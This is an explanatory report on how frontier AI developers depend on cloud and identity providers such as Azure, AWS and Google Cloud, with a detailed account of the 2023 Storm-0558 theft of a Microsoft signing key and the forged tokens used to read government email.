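# AI developers' shared exposure to compromise of cloud and identity providers

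## How AI developers rent computing and identity services

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing and storage from cloud providers, chiefly Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (AWS) and Google (Google Cloud). These providers often also sell them staff sign-in services or email software. Google DeepMind is an exception because Google owns it.

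AI developers that rent computing and identity services rely on the provider for part of their security. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, warned that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly get into position to compromise the data or networks of the provider's customers. What protects a customer at that point depends on which part of the provider the intruder has reached and what the customer has kept out of the provider's control.

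### A researcher's working day

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one such arrangement in enough detail to trace a hypothetical researcher's day at a similar developer. Some details have since changed. In August 2026, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active whether or not anyone needs them.

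When the researcher signs in on a laptop, the request goes to Microsoft Entra ID. Entra ID is an identity provider, a service that checks who a person or program is and confirms their identity to other systems. It also looks for sign-ins that seem unusual for the user, and it can require extra proof before it opens a session. The developer's accounts and access rules are stored in its tenant, a separate area inside a system that Microsoft runs for all its customers. Microsoft uses software, rather than separate machines, to keep tenants apart.

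Entra ID then issues an access token, a digital pass that other systems accept in place of a password. Each token contains facts about the user and names the service it is for, and by default it lasts between 60 and 90 minutes. The researcher rarely notices when one expires. According to Microsoft's *Security tokens*, the identity provider often also issues a refresh token, which the researcher's software can exchange for a new access token as long as the account still has permission.

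Programs also have identities and tokens, and one company's systems can accept those issued by another. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how a customer's program running on Azure can exchange its Entra ID token for a short-lived OpenAI token. OpenAI's system gives the program access because Microsoft's system has already verified its identity.

An identity provider signs every token with a private key that it keeps secret, and it publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them. A mail server that receives a token checks the signature with the public key, along with the expiry time and the name of the intended service. If these are in order, it lets the caller in. In many systems, the server never checks with the identity provider that the provider issued the token.

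The private half of the pair, the signing key, is a far more serious loss than any password, because anyone who copies it can issue passes in other people's names. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls signing keys the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels, since a thief with a valid one can grant itself access to anything within that key's domain. Microsoft replaces its keys periodically for security and can replace them immediately in an emergency, but it had failed to retire the key that Storm-0558, a China-linked hacking group, used in 2023.

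The researcher uses the tokens to read email and edit documents. If the developer rents its office software, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, the provider stores the messages as well as checking who reads them. Alongside plans and arguments about unreleased models, the messages sometimes contain a secret, which is any password, key or certificate that lets a person or program into a system. Some staff paste secrets into email even though they are not supposed to.

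OpenAI uses automated pipelines to test and build its infrastructure code. The pipelines need their own secrets to access the systems they work on, so OpenAI limits who can create or start a pipeline. It also requires more than one person to approve a code change before it goes live. A key management service stores the secrets and releases them only to users and programs with the right role.

The researcher then starts a training run on a cluster, a large group of machines that work as one. Kubernetes, a widely used program, spreads the job across them. Somebody created the machines earlier by sending a request to Azure's control plane, the management layer that creates machines, sets permissions and releases encryption keys. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* distinguishes this from the data plane, through which customers use what they have created. For example, a customer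 sets up a storage account through the control plane, then reads and writes its files through the data plane.

When the run ends, the cluster writes the model's weights to storage. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, described weights as encoding a model's core capabilities and called them "crown jewels", the phrase the Board used for signing keys.

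OpenAI requires several people to approve any request for access to the storage that holds its model weights, and the permission expires after a set time unless someone renews it. A private connection links the storage to the research environment, which reduces the storage's exposure to the internet, and the environment's network blocks outgoing traffic to any address that is not on an approved list. OpenAI says its approval rules are meant to reduce the risk of unauthorised internal access and compromised employee accounts, which are threats from the developer's own side. Anyone opening the weight storage must also pass authentication and authorisation through Azure, so part of the protection depends on Azure's own checks.

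### Four services and what an intruder in each would hold

During the day, the researcher used four services that a provider can supply: sign-in, office software, the control plane, and the underlying machines and storage. A developer can buy all four from one company or from several, and an intruder who gets into one service does not automatically gain access to the others.

Of these services, sign-in would give an intruder the widest reach. An intruder with the identity provider's signing key could forge a token for any account within that key's domain. They would not need a password or the second check on a phone, because the identity provider checks both before it issues a token, and forging one skips that step. The forged token could also work at other companies whose systems accept that provider's tokens. It would fail at a service that uses a different identity provider or requires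 further proof the intruder lacks.

An intruder in an AI developer's office software could read its email and documents, which might include research results and the names of the people who guard the model weights. Email access alone would not let the intruder start a machine or open a storage account. But a message containing a working password or access key could let them into other systems, and an intruder who searches patiently has a good chance of finding one.

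An intruder in the control plane could, for example, grant a new account permission to read the storage that holds the weights, or have the provider release the key that decrypts them. Protections that a customer sets in the control plane do not always extend to the data itself. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that stops users from deleting a database but not from deleting its data through ordinary queries. Azure's control plane authenticates each request before acting on it, so a convincing forged identity could be enough to control it. A failure in sign-in can therefore spread to the other services, while a thief who has only a copy of a disk has no comparable way to reach the control plane or the sign-in service.

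An intruder in the rented machines and storage might control the host, the physical computer that runs a customer's virtual machine, or might copy files straight from the disks. Encryption makes a copied disk useless without the key. Weights in use are harder to protect, because a processor ordinarily needs them decrypted to run the model, and whoever controls the host may be able to read them from memory. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to the customer which software is running, as a promising protection for weights.

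### The shared responsibility model

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* sets out the standard division of security work between cloud providers and their customers. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers everything from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer (the software that divides one real computer into many virtual ones) down to the physical security of its buildings. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and the work this involves depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine must update its operating system, maintain the programs on it and set its firewall. With a storage service, Amazon also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer chooses the encryption options and decides who may read the files.

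The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the type of service, but the customer always keeps some duties. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* lists these as data, endpoints (laptops, phones and other devices), accounts and access management. For sign-in, Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) makes the customer responsible for settings such as multi-factor authentication (a second check at sign-in) and the provider responsible for making sure that the service works.

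This is a sensible way to deal with the problems cloud customers usually have. According to Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility shared fate*, most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, such as a customer leaving a storage area open by mistake. In those cases the customer caused the problem and can fix it.

The shared responsibility model protects customers much less when the provider's half fails, because customers use the provider's tools for nearly everything they do to meet their own duties. For example, if a customer allows only four people to read its model weights, the provider's software stores and enforces that rule. If an intruder controls that software or can pose as one of the four, the weights may be stolen even if the customer followed every recommendation. The remaining safeguards are those that do not rely on the provider: storing encryption keys elsewhere,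 using secrets that work only together with some outside check, and never uploading some data. The customer's own monitoring is of limited help, since the records of activity inside the cloud also come from the provider.

Google acknowledges that the provider's and customer's responsibilities for incident management "aren't easily defined" and that many investigations need close support from the provider. It prefers an approach it calls shared fate, which includes ready-made secure configurations, continuing advice and access to cyber insurance. Most of this helps customers avoid their own mistakes, but it does less for a customer whose settings were correct when the provider's platform failed.

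A developer's own data centre is not necessarily safer than rented computing. Microsoft argues that organisations running their own equipment often leave security work undone for lack of resources. Microsoft has a product to sell, but its argument is a good one for most businesses. Unlike most businesses, frontier developers hold a few files that a foreign intelligence service might go to great lengths to copy. They can still rent machines without letting the provider hold everything needed to open those files.

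### Provider-level intrusions and stolen passwords

In the more common kind of break-in, a thief obtains the password of one customer's employee or tricks the employee into approving a sign-in. The provider's systems work as designed and admit the thief as that employee. The customer can check its sign-in records, reset the password and cancel the tokens, and the provider's other customers are unaffected.

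A provider-level intrusion is a break-in to the provider's own systems, by any method. The method can be as ordinary as in the common case. For example, Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group, got into Microsoft's corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account. The consequences are different, because the intruder may now hold something that can be used against many customers and that none of them can revoke.

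Don Bacon, a US congressman affected by the 2023 intrusion, changed his password after Microsoft emailed him a prompt to do so. The FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong and that the intrusion originated from a compromise affecting Microsoft. A new password could not have kept out someone who was forging tokens. A compromise of the provider can also look at first like a compromise of the customer, even to the provider. Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or compromised devices, and according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it discovered the forged tokens ten days after the first customer's report. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

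Two state-linked groups recur in the record of such intrusions. The first is known as Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft's name for it), Nobelium, APT29 or Cozy Bear, and the US and UK governments attribute it to the SVR, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group mainly targets governments, diplomatic bodies, non-governmental organisations and IT service providers in the United States and Europe. One of its methods is to exploit the trust between a service provider and its customers to reach the customers. The second group, Storm-0558, was behind the 2023 intrusion, and the Board links it to China.

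## Which cloud and identity providers the leading developers depend on

How far an intruder at a provider could reach into an AI developer depends on which of the four services the developer buys there. Computing contracts run to tens of billions of dollars, so companies announce them and describe them to investors. But developers rarely name the company that runs their staff sign-in or email, although sign-in would give an intruder the widest reach.

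The table shows the position of six developers as of late 2026. "Unknown" marks points that the filings and announcements described below leave open.

| Developer | Where it trains models | Where it serves models | Identity provider | Office suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Azure in 2024; has since also signed with AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave | Azure and AWS; others unknown | Microsoft Entra ID for research systems in 2024; now unknown | Unknown |
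| Anthropic | Mainly AWS; also on Google's chips and Nvidia's | AWS, Google Cloud and SpaceX; also sells through Azure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres | Google's own data centres | Google's own | Google Workspace |
| Meta | Its own data centres; also rents from CoreWeave | Its own data centres; others unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | SpaceX's Colossus II | SpaceX's own data centres; others unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
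| Microsoft | Azure | Azure | Microsoft Entra ID | Microsoft 365 |

The last two columns have gaps because public filings leave out many supplier relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the securities filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that only four of 18 business relationships were named on both sides. Suppliers generally named Anthropic when the contract was large relative to their own revenue. Akamai disclosed a seven-year commitment from Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Subscriptions for email or staff sign-in are far smaller, so filings are unlikely to mention them.

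Developers may also prefer not to name their identity providers, since naming them would show attackers where to start. But without those names, nobody outside these companies can count how many of them would be exposed if one provider's signing key were stolen.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented of the six because it had to disclose them for its stock-market listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, disclosed what it owes its main computing suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) set out the terms, and a later amendment raised the Google figure from about $114.5 billion.

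| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least about $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same condition applies to Microsoft, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
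| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft these minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it lost confidence in one provider after an intrusion, it could move its most sensitive work elsewhere, but it might have to keep paying that provider for years unless the intrusion counted as a serious breach of contract. This gives it a strong financial reason to stay.

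Anthropic relies on Amazon more than any other supplier for training. In April 2026 it called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" and reported using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. However, Anthropic's minimum annual payments to Google are higher, because the Google contract is worth more and runs for a shorter time. Cape Fear Advisors put the Google minimum at about $16.5 billion a year, while the Amazon minimum averages roughly $11 billion.

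Google supplies its own AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic announced that several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, enough to power several very large data centres, would start to arrive in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Microsoft became a supplier later, when Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity (Anthropic, 2025). The $44.9 billion in the prospectus is about 50% more.

SpaceX is an unusual supplier for Anthropic because it trains a rival model, Grok. Their original deal dates from May 2026. According to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two data-centre sites, Colossus and Colossus II, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The deal has since grown, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the monthly payment at about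 $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that the original deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, and that Anthropic would use it mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests. To do that, Anthropic has to load Claude's weights onto hardware that a competitor owns. Any protection against SpaceX's administrators, or against an intruder using one of their accounts, depends on how Anthropic and SpaceX have set up those machines.

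Smaller hosts include Akamai, CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave the total of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, as of the November 10 amendment. The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are less than a third of that total.

Anthropic presents this spread of suppliers as a strength. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has built its own software to distribute work across different chips and clouds, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. This is a good defence against shortages and outages but does less against theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from the least protected place that holds one.

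In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. The warning was about commercial rivalry, but an intruder inside one of those companies could see the same information.

Anthropic has begun to lease dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, outside partners will find the sites, secure the power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. This could reduce its reliance on the large clouds' management systems. But the people with physical access to the machines would still work for other companies, and the programme does not cover sign-in or email.

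### OpenAI's move away from a single cloud

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems describes a company with one main cloud, with Entra ID handling sign-in and Azure running the training clusters. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then kept a right of first refusal, meaning it could take on new computing work before OpenAI offered the work to anyone else.

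In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The next month OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. By then it had also made large deals with Oracle and with CoreWeave, which rents out machines built around Nvidia's chips. These 2025 commitments do not establish how OpenAI now divides its training among the suppliers.

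The October 2025 agreement still kept OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models, exclusively on Azure. That restriction has evidently loosened. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* includes data-retention rules for OpenAI's closed models, so Amazon now sells them too. (OpenAI also publishes the weights of a few models, such as gpt-oss-120b, for anyone to download. Nobody needs to break into a cloud to get those.)

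None of these contracts shows which company now checks the identity of OpenAI's staff. After the 2026 Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made changes that affected the research environments covered by the 2024 account, but it may still use Entra ID there. If it does, moving training to Amazon or Oracle would not necessarily end its dependence on Microsoft, because administrators could sign in through Entra ID to manage machines in any of these clouds.

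### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Microsoft train and serve their own models mainly in data centres they control, and their staff sign in through their own identity systems. Neither depends on an outside cloud provider the way Anthropic does, although Microsoft rents capacity from other companies and was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024. If Google suspects that a signing key has leaked, it can replace the key and search its own records the same day, whereas a cloud customer has to ask its provider to do both.

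Microsoft and Google train AI models and also run platforms that intelligence services constantly attack, often for reasons unrelated to AI. Midnight Blizzard and Storm-0558 both broke into Microsoft's systems, and Storm-0558 was after government email. Google disclosed in January 2010 that attackers in China had entered its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Intruders looking for government email may end up inside a company that also trains AI models.

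How much this matters depends on the barriers between a company's cloud business, its office systems and its AI research. Outsiders know very little about those barriers, so they cannot easily judge whether a developer that owns its cloud is safer than a careful developer that rents one.

Meta and SpaceX also own data centres, but Meta rents extra capacity and SpaceX rents some of its own out. Meta builds its data centres mainly for its own products, and CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Meta had committed to pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May 2026 and had agreed to rent out capacity at the same site to Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said it decided to lease out Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2, as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude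 Code growth* reported. SpaceX is therefore a provider as well as a developer, and a break-in there could affect two frontier developers.

Google is in a similar position, since Gemini and Claude both run on its chips. A developer that owns a cloud depends less on outside providers, but it also provides computing to its competitors.

### Who holds the weights when a cloud sells the model

The large clouds also sell access to other companies' models, Amazon through Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Foundry. A bank that already uses AWS can call Claude through Bedrock without a separate contract with Anthropic. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers used Claude this way, and that Claude was the only frontier model on all three clouds.

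A developer that sells a model through a cloud provider usually puts a copy of the model's weights there. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, hosted on Anthropic's website, explains that computing each answer requires direct access to the weights. A provider that runs the model itself must therefore hold the weights wherever it answers requests.

A cloud that offers a model does not always run its own copy, because it can instead pass the customer's request to machines elsewhere. When Microsoft first offered Claude in its Copilot assistant in September 2025, it told customers that the models ran outside Microsoft-managed environments. Who operates the copy can therefore differ by marketplace, and sometimes by model.

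According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon sets up a dedicated deployment account for each company whose models it sells and runs the models inside AWS. The company cannot access that account. This protects Bedrock's customers, since Anthropic, for example, cannot read what a bank asks Claude there. But Anthropic also cannot inspect the account that holds its own model, so it would have to rely on Amazon to notice if an intruder copied the weights.

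AWS makes a stronger promise about customers' data than about model weights. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock, in which no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can access customer data. AWS adds that the services handling the weights must produce signed proof of the software they are running. This should make it harder for an administrator, or someone posing as one, to install altered software, but it falls short of an explicit promise that nobody at AWS can read the weights.

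AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* advertises "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", which is Amazon's description of its own product. The protections may well be strong, but outsiders can't tell from that phrase how well they would withstand an intruder in Amazon's control plane.

The promise about customer data also has exceptions. Bedrock stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so automated systems can check it for abuse, and AWS staff may review what those systems flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, Bedrock keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. Amazon holds the stored traffic itself and does not share it with either developer, so an intruder looking for customers' prompts would find them at Amazon.

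Who operates the models Microsoft sells depends on the model. Microsoft has long stated in its documentation that it hosts the OpenAI models it sells in its own Azure environment, and that the service does not interact with any that OpenAI operates. Microsoft therefore operates those copies, much as Amazon does on Bedrock. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement that Claude would be available in Foundry does not specify who runs it there or who can read its weights.

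Google operates its own Gemini models on Vertex AI. Anthropic's announcements confirm that Google also sells Claude there and that Claude runs on Google's chips, so Claude's weights probably sit in Google's data centres. The announcements do not explain whether Google's staff or Anthropic's manage the copy that Vertex customers use, so it is unclear who could read the weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic also announced a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, which offers its full set of developer tools through a customer's existing AWS account with "no additional credentials". Customers have one less password or key to lose, but anyone who takes over a customer's AWS account, or convincingly impersonates it, could use Claude as that customer.

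## The stolen Microsoft signing key of 2023

In May and June 2023, the group Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials without their passwords. It had obtained one of the private keys that Microsoft uses to sign access tokens, and used the key to make its own tokens. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its competitors and several victims. Microsoft has called the group Antique Typhoon since August 2024.

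### How a token is signed, checked and forged

An identity provider signs a token by running its text and the private key through a calculation and attaching the result, called a signature. If anyone changes even one character of the text, the signature no longer matches.

Microsoft publishes lists of its current public keys, and each token carries a label for the key that signed it. A mail server that receives a token finds the public key with that label and uses it to check the signature. The server should also check the token's expiry time and intended service, and confirm that the key is allowed to sign tokens for the kind of account the token is for.

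That last check matters because a large provider has several signing keys for separate groups of accounts. Microsoft has one set for personal accounts, such as those for Outlook.com or Xbox, and another for work accounts in Entra ID, which was called Azure Active Directory in 2023. A key's domain is the group of accounts it may be used to authenticate.

Within that domain, a token signed with a stolen key passes all of these checks. *Vouchsafe* (2026), which proposes a different kind of identity system, describes the theft of a private key as a total compromise in any system built on signatures. The service checking the token cannot tell the thief from the key's owner until a warning reaches it.

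Forged tokens are also harder to trace than stolen passwords. A thief who signs in with a stolen password appears in the customer's sign-in records, perhaps from an unusual place. According to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, a thief can forge tokens offline, so the customer has no record of their issue. Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with.

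A provider can reduce the problem by recording every token it issues and having its own services reject any token missing from the record. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that outside services that rely on the provider to identify their users cannot make this check.

### The failures that opened Exchange Online

Microsoft designed its sign-in system for personal accounts more than 20 years before the Board's review, and its engineers replaced the signing keys by hand. Microsoft later automated key replacement for business accounts and intended to do the same for personal accounts, but it had not done so by 2023. In the meantime, it replaced the personal account keys infrequently.

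Wiz found that the certificate for one of those keys, the public record that accompanies it, was valid from April 5, 2016 to April 4, 2021. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021, but unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems delayed its removal. The same year, Microsoft had a major cloud outage that it linked to manual key replacement, and it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The 2016 key stayed on the list of trusted keys for more than two years after its certificate expired.

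Microsoft's caution after the outage was understandable, because a botched key change locks customers out immediately, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. But Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys that were still trusted, so nothing prompted them to resume changing keys.

Up to this point, only personal accounts should have been at risk. The risk to businesses came from a change Microsoft made in September 2018 for customers who wanted applications to accept both personal and work accounts. It began publishing the public keys for both types of account in one list. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company updated its documentation to explain which keys were valid for which accounts, but did not build a check for this into the software libraries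 it gave developers.

In 2022 Microsoft's mail developers started using the common list for Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service for organisations. They assumed that the libraries performed the whole check, so they did not add the missing part. From then on, Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for access to business mailboxes.

Anyone with the 2016 key could now get into what the Cyber Safety Review Board called "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. If Exchange Online had rejected consumer keys, Storm-0558 could still have read personal mail, but not the State Department's mail. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture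 inadequate.

Microsoft (2023) also disclosed a design flaw in its webmail service that let the intruders use one token to get new ones. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw and the missing check.

### What Storm-0558 read

The first known mailbox access was on May 15, 2023. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

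Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations included the State and Commerce Departments and three think tanks. Outside the United States, the victims included four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational ones. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China, were among the individuals affected. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

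None of the victims that the Board names is an AI developer, but the key would have opened the mailboxes of any AI developer that used Exchange Online. The choice of victims reflects what Storm-0558 wanted in those weeks. Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing the information it could gain against the risk of being noticed. Some of the State Department mailboxes belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

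### How the State Department found the intrusion

On June 15 the State Department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day it received several alerts from a rule it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to Exchange Online mailboxes. The team knew which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and how they behaved, so it could set alerts for anything different.

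Big Yellow Taxi had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal. The team rated it a moderate-level event but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft on Friday, June 16.

State could write the rule only because it paid for a premium licence that included the log. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and the Board heard that few organisations studied the log in detail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later reproduced the way the intruders extracted mail, though it could not forge a token without the stolen key, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Other organisations could have found this evidence if Microsoft had given them the log and they had known what to look for.

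Microsoft turned on the extra logging for victims without the licence, but it had not collected their older records. The Commerce Department learned on June 23 that it was a victim and received only part of the data it requested, which prevented a complete assessment. Microsoft's early advice to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was that the intruders were probably stealing tokens from phones and other devices, so the centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, which did not advance the investigation.

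Microsoft's analysts made the same wrong assumption until they noticed that the intruders' mail sessions did not match any tokens in Microsoft's records. They then suspected that someone had stolen a signing key for business accounts, but on June 26 they found that the tokens were signed with the old consumer key.

The intruders' use of this key made the investigation much easier. No Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key, and Microsoft had stopped signing anything with the 2016 key, so any token signed with it after that had to be a forgery. Investigators could search for the key and count the victims. If Storm-0558 had stolen a key in everyday use, its tokens would have been mixed in with genuine ones signed with the same key, and the count would have been much less certain.

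Accounts differ on when Microsoft shut the intruders out. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, which is hard to reconcile with its discovery of the key's role on June 26. Microsoft says it blocked the key in its webmail service on June 27, finished replacing it on June 29 and blocked the remaining tokens for consumer accounts on July 3. Microsoft's dates fit the other events better, and they mean that Storm-0558 could still use the key for about 11 days after State raised the alarm. Microsoft's first reports to the Commerce Department dated a theft of the department's data to June 21, within that period.

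### How the key was taken

Microsoft has never established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned a team to each. Each team tried to prove how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The hypotheses ranged from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. The work was still going on nine months after the discovery.

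The strongest lead was an earlier break-in by the same group. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network from that device. The intruders captured and reused one of the engineer's tokens, and had access between April and August 2021. They looked in particular for documents on managing Azure and on identity systems. Microsoft suspects a connection to the 2023 theft, mainly because this is the only other time it knows of Storm-0558 entering its network, but it has no direct evidence.

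In its September 2023 post, Microsoft explained in detail how that break-in could have led to the theft of the key. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a file recording what was in the program's memory at that moment. The dump should not have contained the key, but Microsoft said a software bug had let it through. Staff then moved the file from the isolated signing environment to a debugging system on the corporate network, which the engineer's compromised account could access. Scans for stray secrets there missed the key. Microsoft had no logs showing that Storm-0558 copied the file, but it called this the "most probable mechanism" of the theft and said its technical investigation was complete.

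Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key. Soon after publishing its post about the theft, it realised the post was inaccurate, and it told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023. Customers did not learn of the error until March 12, 2024, more than six months after publication, when Microsoft added a correction following repeated questions from the Board. Before the correction, Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material".

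The Board was right to disagree. If a provider knows how a thief took a key, it can close that route and check whether anything else was taken the same way. Without that knowledge, customers cannot tell whether the route is still open. For six months, Microsoft's customers believed the company had found and fixed the cause, and some may have based security decisions on that belief. The Board also found that it was still unresolved whether Storm-0558 had taken other keys.

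Even after the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that staff mistakes allowed key material to leave the signing environment, and that the intruders reached the material through the engineer's account. As of June 2026, Microsoft had not updated the post again.

It is also unclear how long Storm-0558 had the key. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*, written before the correction, estimated that the group could have held it for over two years before its discovery. That estimate depended on the crash-dump explanation, so it is now only a possibility. Microsoft cannot rule it out because the logs are missing, and a thief who had the key in 2021 would have had a long time to try it on services other than email.

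### How many other applications trusted the key

Microsoft said the intruders had used forged tokens only on Exchange Online and Outlook.com. In July 2023, Wiz investigated what else the key could have given access to. Its researchers compared archived copies of Microsoft's public key lists and found that one key had disappeared between June 27 and July 5. Its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. They then identified which kinds of application relied on the lists that had included it.

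| Accounts the application accepted | Exposure to the stolen key, according to Wiz |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Exposed |
| Personal accounts and work accounts from any organisation | Exposed for personal accounts, and for work accounts too if the application did not check which kind of key had signed the token |
| Work accounts from any organisation | Exposed only if the developer had set it to use the common key list by mistake |
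| Work accounts from one organisation | Not exposed |

These findings apply only to applications using version 2.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol, but that still covers personal accounts in SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive and on many outside websites that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button. Each application's developer was responsible for checking the type of key, a step that Microsoft's own mail developers had missed. Microsoft added the check to its official development kit on July 12, 2023.

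Microsoft publicly dismissed Wiz's analysis. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*, a company spokesperson described it as "hypothetical attack scenarios" that Microsoft had not seen in practice, and an earlier statement called it "speculative". But Shir Tamari, who wrote the analysis, said that Microsoft's engineers had helped correct it and eventually approved all of it. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, called the analysis "unimpeachable". Microsoft also said that the flaw affected only applications that accepted personal accounts and had the validation error, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too*.

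Wiz's account of what the key could open and Microsoft's account of what it had seen the thieves do could both be right. The Cyber Safety Review Board later supported Wiz's main point, finding that the key could also have given access to other Microsoft applications and to non-Microsoft ones. It also reported that Microsoft was confident, based on extensive log analysis, that Storm-0558 had used the key only to access email.

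That confidence is reasonable for services where Microsoft holds the records, at least for the months its logs cover. It is much less justified for applications that other companies run, because most of them did not record which key had signed each token, so their owners could not look for forgeries afterwards. Some also stored their own copies of Microsoft's key lists and could have kept accepting the stolen key after Microsoft withdrew it, until they refreshed those copies.

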